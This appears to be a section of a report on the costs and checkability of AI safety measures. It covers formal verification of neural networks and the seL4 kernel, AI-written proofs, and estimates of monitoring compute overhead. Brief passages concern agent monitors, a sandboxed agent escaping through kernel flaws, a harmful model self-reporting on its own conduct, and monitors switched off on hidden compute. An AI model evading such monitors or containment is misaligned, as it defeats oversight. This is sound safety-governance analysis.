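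Giving investigators deeper access can leave the public with less evidence to check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only Anthropic's internal report as evidence, and the company redacted nothing from the review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much closer access, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers of this more expensive investigation have to take more of the reasoning on trust.

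## Mathematical results: certified robustness and formal verification

Outsiders can check a mathematical proof without trusting the developer or the investigator who produced it. Proofs about small neural networks are also cheap. In the 2026 verification competition, the best tool settled 94% of its cases for at most about 8 cents each. But no published proof covers a broad safety property of a large language model. AI has cut the time needed to write some proofs about ordinary software and mathematics from years to weeks, so the code around a model is now much easier to verify than the model itself.

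### What a certificate states

A certified guarantee has the form

for every input x in S, the output f(x) has property P

where f is the network and S is a defined set of inputs. For an image classifier, S might contain every version of one photograph in which no pixel's brightness changes by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. P might be that "stop sign" scores higher than every other label.

The input set S and the property P must both be defined exactly. "The model never helps anyone build a weapon" can't be proved as stated, because it doesn't define which texts count as help. Unlike adversarial search, a proof rules out every bad input in S, but it doesn't cover inputs outside S.

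S is especially hard to choose for text. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test cases for small sentence classifiers. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways, turned every version into a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box containing all the lists. A proof then covers every point in the box, including many that match no real sentence. It doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box, or the separate language model that turns sentences into numbers. The designers suggest using such classifiers as filters in front of larger models, which is realistic because each has only about 4,000 parameters.

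### Why exact verification is hard

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If each unit is fixed as either on (passing on its input) or off (outputting zero), the network is linear and easy to check. With m units whose state is unknown, there are up to 2ᵐ combinations of on and off, so 50 such units allow up to about 10¹⁵.

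Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. Checking whether a given input violates the property is quick, but no known method always finds a violating input quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

Some of the competition's test networks show why verification is hard. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random logic formulas, each a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and turned each formula into a ReLU network. One part of the network calculates whether the conditions hold, and another checks that each input is exactly 0 or 1. The network can produce the "satisfied" output only if some assignment of true and false values meets all the conditions. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve all such formulas quickly too.

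This result concerns the worst case, and many practical networks are easier.

### How bound propagation saves time

Most verifiers avoid trying every combination by calculating limits on each unit's output, layer by layer. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and a tiny network calculates

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The true maximum of y is 1, because only one of the two units can be on at a time. The fastest method, interval arithmetic, bounds each unit separately. Each can reach 1, so the method gives an upper bound of 2 for y. If the safety property is that y never exceeds 1.5, interval arithmetic can't prove it, even though the property holds.

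Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each unit depends on x. For a unit whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, it uses the straight-line limit

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

Here the first unit is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels and y is at most 1, which proves the property with slightly more arithmetic.

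In a deeper network, the straight lines leave gaps that build up from layer to layer. The verifier can reduce these gaps with branch and bound, which takes a unit that could be either on or off, treats each state as a separate case and recalculates the limits for both. Each round of splitting can double the number of cases, so 20 rounds could produce about a million. If the verifier runs out of time, it returns "unknown", which isn't evidence that the network is unsafe.

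### What the verification competition measured

The competition gives each tool a network, a property and a time limit. A tool scores by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it. These are some of the tasks:

| Network | Parameters | Cases | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 20 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 2 minutes |
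| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| TinyImageNet photo classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 seconds |
| VGG16 photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a GPU. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. The time limits for the whole track add up to 132 hours, so a complete run would cost at most about $264 at $2 per GPU-hour.

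Proofs were harder to get than violations. The entrant SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs a standard attack and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Some of the shortfall in both is because it recorded results on fewer groups of tasks than the winner. Still, the gap between the two percentages suggests that most of a verifier's sophistication is needed to prove that no bad input exists.

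The 94% is a poor guide to how verification would do on a network from outside the contest, because participants vote on the tasks and the designers choose time limits that make a contest possible. Most image cases also involve tiny changes to a single picture, and in one group the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre.

The neural network verification competition VNN-COMP is gaining participants much faster than its networks are growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams, and 13 tools took part in 2026. But the largest network, VGG16, has been in the competition since 2022, and Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model is over 230 times its size.

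Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Rounding also causes disputes, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic and real networks don't use it. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

### The accuracy lost to certified training

Developers can train a network so that simple bounds work well on it. Ordinary adversarial training penalises the worst output an attack finds. Certified training also penalises the worst output the calculated bounds allow, which pushes the network towards weights that are easy to analyse.

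Ladner and colleagues include six image classifiers trained in this way, each tested on 10,000 images:

| Images and allowed change per pixel | Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Proved correct for every allowed change | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
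| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The table does not include ordinarily trained versions of the same networks, so this estimate of the accuracy loss uses a network with a different architecture. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that Shafahi and colleagues tested was 95.0% accurate, which suggests a loss of roughly 10 percentage points for the smaller change and nearly 40 for the larger one.

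Their adversarially trained classifier got 87.3% of ordinary images right, and 45.8% under attack at the larger change. The certified network got 57.2% and 35.5%, so it was about 30 points less accurate on ordinary images and its robust accuracy was about 10 points lower. But the 35.5% is proved, while a better attack could lower the 45.8%.

Verification compute also affects the scores. At the smaller change, the wide network scores 60.3% and the standard one 66.0%, but the verifier left 14.3% of the wide network's images undecided. If all the undecided images for both networks were safe, the wide network would score higher, with 74.6% against 72.6%. Across the six networks, 2,994 cases reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer, using about 832 hours of computing.

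### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing doesn't analyse the weights at all, so it works on a classifier of any size. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this answer stays the same for every input within the distance

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the top answer. Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal function, turns that probability into a number of standard deviations. The distance R is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input.

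The true probability is unknown, so the method estimates it from the copies. If all n copies agree and the tester accepts a chance α of being wrong,

p = α^(1/n)

With 100,000 copies and α at 0.001, p is 0.99993. Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, so the certified radius is 3.8σ. More copies help very little:

| Copies, all agreeing | p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
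| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ |

Doubling the radius from 3.81σ would take more than 500 trillion copies. The radius also shrinks quickly when copies disagree, dropping to about 1.26σ if 90,000 of the 100,000 agree. Adding more noise raises σ without extra compute, but it makes the inputs harder to recognise and the network less accurate.

The certified distances are small. On ImageNet, a large photo collection, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over a colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels, shifts each colour value by a third of one step on the 0–255 scale.

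Certifying one input with 100,000 copies takes 100,000 times the compute of ordinary inference, and every further input takes the same again. At that ratio, certifying an exchange that normally costs 6.7 cents would cost $6,700. This figure only illustrates the scale, since the theorem covers classifiers with numerical inputs and would need adapting for text. The guarantee is also statistical. At an error allowance of 0.001, up to 1,000 of every million certificates could be wrong.

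### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Someone who understands how a network works may be able to prove things about it with much less computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list, then proved lower limits on the models' accuracy using 102 different proof strategies.

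The simplest proof runs the model on every possible list. For four numbers with 64 possible values each, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists. A shorter proof uses the model's mechanism, which is to attend most to the largest number and then copy it to the output. The proof can bound the attention and copying steps separately. If this requires 64³ cases instead of 64⁴, the total falls to about 262,000.

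The shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, because each step of the reasoning discards some detail. Guarantees were tighter when the explanation of the mechanism was more accurate. Gross and colleagues found that the main obstacle was small errors with no recognisable pattern. The proof has to allow for these errors at every step, and they add up.

A language model can't be checked on every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. A proof would have to rely on understanding how the model works internally, which nobody has for a large model. A compact proof would have to account for everything in the network that could affect the property being proved, whereas the audits described earlier looked for one hidden objective.

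### Proving the software around a model: seL4

Ordinary software is much easier to verify than neural networks, and some of it matters greatly for AI safety. For example, a developer that runs an agent in a sandbox relies on the operating system to contain it. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which memory and devices each program can use. Its developers proved that the C code behaves exactly as a formal specification describes.

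Their labour figures are unusually detailed:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Writing the kernel, including a prototype | 2.2 |
| Proof work specific to seL4 | 11 |
| Research and reusable proof tools | 9 |

The seL4 proof took 20 person-years, about nine times as much labour as the code, or five times if the reusable tools are left out. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years, including design and documentation. The original proof covered 7,500 lines of C but not 1,200 lines of assembly and start-up code.

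At $150 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, the 20 person-years spent verifying seL4 come to $6 million. That is expensive compared with ordinary testing, but not compared with other high-assurance work. The seL4 team cited an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code for a demanding security certification, which would come to $87 million for seL4.

Verifying the C code also uncovered 144 defects that earlier use of the kernel had missed. Student projects and work on another version of the kernel had uncovered 16 before verification began.

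Running speed fell only slightly. An optimised version took 224 processor cycles to pass a message between programs, compared with 206 for hand-written assembly in a similar kernel, but the team had not yet verified the optimised code when they measured it.

Maintaining the proof takes ongoing work. One new feature changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke assumptions used throughout the proof. Each type of processor also needs further work. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, announced proofs for the AArch64 processor design of functional correctness in 2024, protection against unauthorised changes in 2025 and protection against information leaks in August 2026.

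A verified kernel could stop an agent from escaping through a flaw in the kernel. It wouldn't help if an engineer mistakenly gave the agent a password or an internet connection, and the proof assumes that the hardware works correctly.

### What AI has done to proof-writing labour

AI's ability to write proofs improved very quickly in 2026. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) showed two reasoning models failing to prove a representative theorem from seL4 after thinking for about a minute each. In August, Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting its proof so that a computer can check every step.

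According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of agents took 11 days to write 13 million lines in Lean, a proof-checking language. One researcher gave occasional high-level instructions. The agents failed in their first attempts because they lost track of the project. They succeeded after switching to software that mapped the dependencies between theorems.

The run used about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each of the 29,500 theorems in the final proof. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* gives an illustrative price of $300,000, or $50 per million tokens. At the $75 per million that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.1's output in 2025, the price would be $450,000. Neither figure includes input tokens, and failed attempts may be extra. The human project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem had £1 million over five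 years. A research grant and a token bill aren't strictly comparable, but the run clearly saved time.

Axiom Math's project used more people. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes staff directing dozens of agents for 24 days to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a result whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 human contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. If all of them had worked all 24 days, the total would be about two person-years, not counting any preparation. The agents wrote 43.1 million lines and exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record.

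Software has benefited as well. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's Russian news report, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). They show that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the tested code crash. This is a weaker property than seL4's, since a program can avoid crashing and still do the wrong thing. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes Google DeepMind agents that wrote over three million lines of proof for the core cryptographic protections in Signal, a messaging app.

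AI can also write the verifiers. Two people at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8. It came second in the neural network competition, solving 3,108 cases, 56 fewer than the winner.

seL4's 20 person-years are therefore a poor estimate of what a similar proof would cost today. A developer could probably do it for far less, although none of these projects published a full account of staff time and compute.

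### Why this doesn't solve the problem for AI models

All of these projects began with a precise goal. Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs, already had a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic used a comparison program to confirm that the agents had proved that statement. For the software libraries, Anthropic converted existing tests into specifications automatically. Nobody has a comparably precise definition of safe behavior for a general-purpose model.

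Writing that statement takes human judgement, and a mistake in it can make a correct proof worthless. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that cheaper proofs have moved the bottleneck to specification and modelling. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells help with both, but the argument is sound. Nobody will read 43 million lines of proof, so readers have to rely on the checking program and examine the statement it checked.

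Language models don't yet write specifications reliably. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations of written rules into formal ones usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning. In one study it describes, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions of customer-service agents didn't reliably make them complete tasks safely. For example, an agent stopped from issuing an improper refund may still leave the customer's order half cancelled.

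Some useful rules are easy to state exactly, such as "the agent cannot write to files outside this folder". The operating system can enforce that rule whatever the model does, so a proof about that software is enough. "The agent deletes only what the user would want deleted" depends on the model's judgement, so the developer would need a specification of what the user would want and a proof that the network meets it.

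That proof could be infeasible even with a perfect specification. Programmers divide software into parts with known purposes, so a proof can deal with each part in turn, but training produces billions of weights that nobody has divided this way. An AI that writes proofs faster helps only if a reasonably short proof exists, and complexity theorists expect that some networks have no bad inputs but also no short proof of that fact. AI could still help by finding structure that people have missed, as in the compact proofs, but nobody has shown this for a large model.

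### Forecasts for guaranteed-safe systems

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A developer would write a formal safety specification, build a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, and use a verifier to show that the system meets the specification within that model. Nobody has built such a system for a general-purpose AI, so any cost estimate is a forecast. The world model could easily cost more than the proof, and the labour figures from mathematics and software don't cover building it.

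Forecasts about ordinary verification are better supported. The seL4 team expected that proving a similar kernel with their existing tools would take 6 person-years, or 8 including writing the code. That was twice the standard estimate of 4 person-years for building such a kernel without proof. They made this forecast well before AI could do any of the work.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) goes further and argues that verification now saves money overall, because developers can use AI-written code at full speed only if a machine checks it. The evidence is the experience of one formal methods specialist, who does not claim that others would get the same results.

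## Company compute accounts and financial projections

Cost figures for a whole company or industry are the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic estimates that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development (R&D) compute in one week of July 2026, but this doesn't show the cost of any particular safety method. In September, analysts at the bank Barclays projected that monitoring would add about $44 billion to the AI industry's computing costs in 2027.

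### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic published the estimate on 17 September, along with measurements of how much of its research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its AI agents. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

The estimate covers 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic tallied its compute for the week and calculated what share of the R&D portion went to safety research. It calls the estimate conservative because it didn't count work that advanced both safety and capabilities, or the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers.

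The company also warns that safety research often needs less compute than frontier training, so safety's share of compute doesn't directly show how much effort goes into it. For example, if a fifth of a company's researchers work on safety and each uses a quarter as much compute as a colleague on another team, safety gets 5.9% of the compute.

The 6% is best read as safety's rough share of research effort, not as an overhead, because safety research as a whole doesn't protect any particular body of work to measure it against. The share can also change when safety work doesn't. If a training run that used 40% of R&D compute ended and the company moved those chips to serving customers, safety's share would rise from 6% to 10%. The figure covers only one week, so it doesn't show how much the share normally varies.

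The 6% probably also excludes most of the costs relevant here, since it leaves out the classifiers and, under Anthropic's rule on mixed work, apparently RLHF too.

News outlets define another of Anthropic's figures, 12%, differently. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven R&D, while EconoTimes describes it as AI-driven work's share of all R&D compute.

Anthropic's figures on agent oversight allow a better estimate of labour. According to IT之家, monitors that review finished work flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of the highest priority go to people. If each took half an hour to review, those 50 would take 25 hours a week, less than one full-time job. Reading all 100,000 at that rate would take about 1,250 full-time staff.

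### What counts as safety work

Safety's share of R&D compute can depend more on how mixed work is counted than on any error in measuring compute. Suppose 6% of R&D compute goes to pure safety research and another 20% to mixed work, which helps both safety and capabilities. Safety's share is 6% if none of the mixed work counts, 16% if half does and 26% if all of it does.

Two proposals from November 2026 would leave all of it out. Dean and Larsen classify compute as "capabilities" if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count too much work as capabilities than too little. They want a definition that companies can't get round by relabeling their projects. They note that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work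 would achieve that, but would leave companies no room to spend their remaining compute on safety.

Both proposals are meant to help slow AI development by limiting capabilities research. A strict definition of safety research suits that purpose, because a company could otherwise continue a training run by calling it safety research. It works much less well for estimating what safety costs, because the total would exclude any method that also makes the model more useful.

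The choice of base matters as well. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of a company's compute disclosure:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed back into training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

If all the non-capabilities R&D is safety research, the company could report any of these figures:

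| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research as a share of all compute | 4 / 100 | 4% |
| Safety research as a share of R&D | 4 / 68 | 5.9% |
| Safety research and classifiers as a share of all compute | 8 / 100 | 8% |
| Classifiers as a share of customer inference | 4 / 21 | 19% |

Only the 19% is an overhead. It is far higher than the roughly 1% that Anthropic reports for its current misuse classifiers, but the example is meant only to show the format.

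### Calculating overhead from a log

The log that Dean and Larsen propose would be more useful than the published summary. Each entry for a monitoring job would record its GPU-hours, the model it used and a pointer to the workload it was checking. With those pointers, an auditor could calculate

overhead = GPU-hours of monitoring jobs / GPU-hours of the workloads they check

The auditor could do this separately for training, evaluations and customer traffic, which would settle much of the uncertainty about OpenAI's 20%.

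GPU-hours need adjusting before they can be compared, because chips differ in speed. If a monitor uses 10 hours on an old chip to check 100 hours of work on a new chip that is 2.5 times as fast, the raw overhead is 10%, but the monitor did only 4% as much computing. Dean and Larsen would convert all GPU-hours to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, and publish the conversion ratios.

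The log would still omit monitoring that runs inside the main model's own job. Activation probes work this way, and so does a technique described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026). After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation for misuse. The model has already processed the conversation and stored the intermediate results, so the check only requires processing the instruction and generating a few output tokens.

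At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Self-assessment runs after the model answers, so it can't block the answer. It would also be weak protection against a model that was trying to cause harm, since the model would be reporting on its own conduct. But it shows that developers are still finding ways to make monitoring cheaper, which matters for any projection that assumes a fixed rate for monitoring costs.

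### The Barclays projection

Barclays' projection comes from investment analysts led by Ross Sandler and is not a measurement. 赵, in *“AI安全”的市场意义*, a Chinese financial news article, sets out the calculation for 2027:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Training compute | $132 billion |
| Inference compute | $114 billion |
| Total base | $246 billion |
| Monitored training compute (post-training, including reinforcement learning) | $104 billion |
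| Monitored inference compute | $114 billion |
| Total monitored | About $219 billion |

(The two monitored amounts add up to $218 billion, presumably because of rounding.) The rest is multiplication:

extra cost = 0.20 × $219 billion = $43.8 billion

share of base = 43.8 / 246 = 17.8%

Barclays' arithmetic is right, but it assumes that all inference will be monitored, because it expects nearly every model in 2027 to be more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's 20% came from monitoring internal research, and its August rule covered only work with tools. Much of the $114 billion would presumably go on customers' requests, including ordinary chats. Barclays may be right that developers will eventually monitor customers' agents just as closely, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't show that they will.

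The projection also treats all post-training as monitored inference, although updating the model's weights isn't inference. If generating answers used 70% of post-training compute, monitoring post-training would cost $14.6 billion instead of $20.8 billion.

Barclays then applies the same 20% to every developer, although OpenAI said its own overhead varied substantially between workloads. Barclays also keeps the rate constant over time. Its figure for 2028 is $76 billion, again about 18% of the base, which is an implied $420 billion or so. If better engineering halved the overhead by then, the cost would be $38 billion, less than Barclays' figure for 2027, even with about 70% more computing than in that year. The overhead of Anthropic's misuse classifiers fell by much more than half.

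Changing the rate and the amount monitored gives very different totals:

| Overhead | All $219 billion monitored | Only the $104 billion of post-training monitored |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $43.8 billion (17.8% of base) | $20.8 billion (8.5%) |
| 5% | $11.0 billion (4.5%) | $5.2 billion (2.1%) |
| 1% | $2.2 billion (0.9%) | $1.0 billion (0.4%) |

The 5% row shows the cost if monitoring became four times as efficient. The 1% figure is close to the cost of Anthropic's misuse classifiers, but these do a narrower job than agent monitors, so agent monitoring may not become that cheap.

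A more defensible calculation would apply each published rate to the kind of work it came from, 20% for post-training and 1% for inference. The result is about $22 billion, which is 9% of the base and half of Barclays' total. This estimate still extrapolates from two companies to a whole industry, and it would be too low if customers' agents needed the more expensive monitoring.

Monitoring may not add its full cost to a developer's spending. Developers already run some monitors, so the base may already include part of the cost. A company that can't get more chips would have to take the compute from other work. If every developer kept its budget fixed and monitored as much as Barclays assumes, the industry would do about 15% less other computing (1 − 1/1.178).

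### Profit margins and delay

Barclays also expects safety costs to help push AI companies' gross margins on inference from over 80% at some companies towards 65% in the long run. If monitoring adds 20% to inference costs, most of that fall would have to come from something else, such as other safety costs or lower prices. At an 80% margin, inference costs $20 per $100 of revenue. Adding 20% raises that to $24 and lowers the margin to 76%. Reaching 65% would take a 75% increase in costs.

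The $44 billion figure does not account for delay. According to 赵, Barclays found that Western companies behind the frontier usually take 35 to 40 days to match a leading model. A two-week pause, like OpenAI's halt to reinforcement learning, would use up more than a third of that lead if it delayed a release by two weeks. For a leading developer, losing that time could easily matter more than the computing bill.

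### What a company would have to disclose

A company could give readers enough information to check its monitoring overhead in a sentence or two. Here is an invented example: "From 1 to 14 March, monitors used 2 million H100-equivalent GPU-hours to check 20 million GPU-hours of inference. We used 50 million GPU-hours for all inference and 100 million in total." Readers could calculate that the overhead was 10% of the monitored inference, 4% of all inference and 2% of total compute, and that the monitors covered 40% of inference.

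The company would also need to describe its method, including which jobs count as monitoring, how it converts between types of chip and how it treats checks that share the main model's computation. A single period could be unusual, so the company should publish the figure regularly. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and a list of any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. They want companies to publish it where false statements carry penalties, such as in financial reports.

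Company compute accounts don't help much if outsiders have to take the totals on trust. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that auditors have to check both that the compute they can see is used as the company claims and that the company isn't hiding any more. Hidden compute matters for safety as well as accounting because a company could switch off its monitors there.

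Auditors can roughly check a company's compute log against outside estimates of its total compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how the research group estimates the computing power that the largest developers use, which differs from what they own because some rent most of it. If a company's log added up to far less than the estimate, an auditor would have good reason to ask about the rest.

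Confidentiality is an obstacle, but auditors can work around some of it. A company that wanted to hide its total compute could show its logs to an auditor and let the auditor publish only percentages. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR had the right to say whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. A compute auditor would need the same right, because readers couldn't otherwise tell whether a company had removed trade secrets or unfavorable facts.

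The outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to embed could verify the 6% figure, but it would still be a share of research compute.

Even a good audit of a whole company may be too imprecise to verify a small compute overhead. Dean and Larsen think that extra safeguards could limit the error in compute disclosures to about 6% when companies are trying hard to mislead the auditor. If that means 6% of total compute, the auditor could easily detect a cut in capabilities research from 66% to 20%, but couldn't tell whether a monitor uses 1% or 3%. To measure the monitor's overhead, the auditor could run the same sample of work with and without it and compare the compute used.
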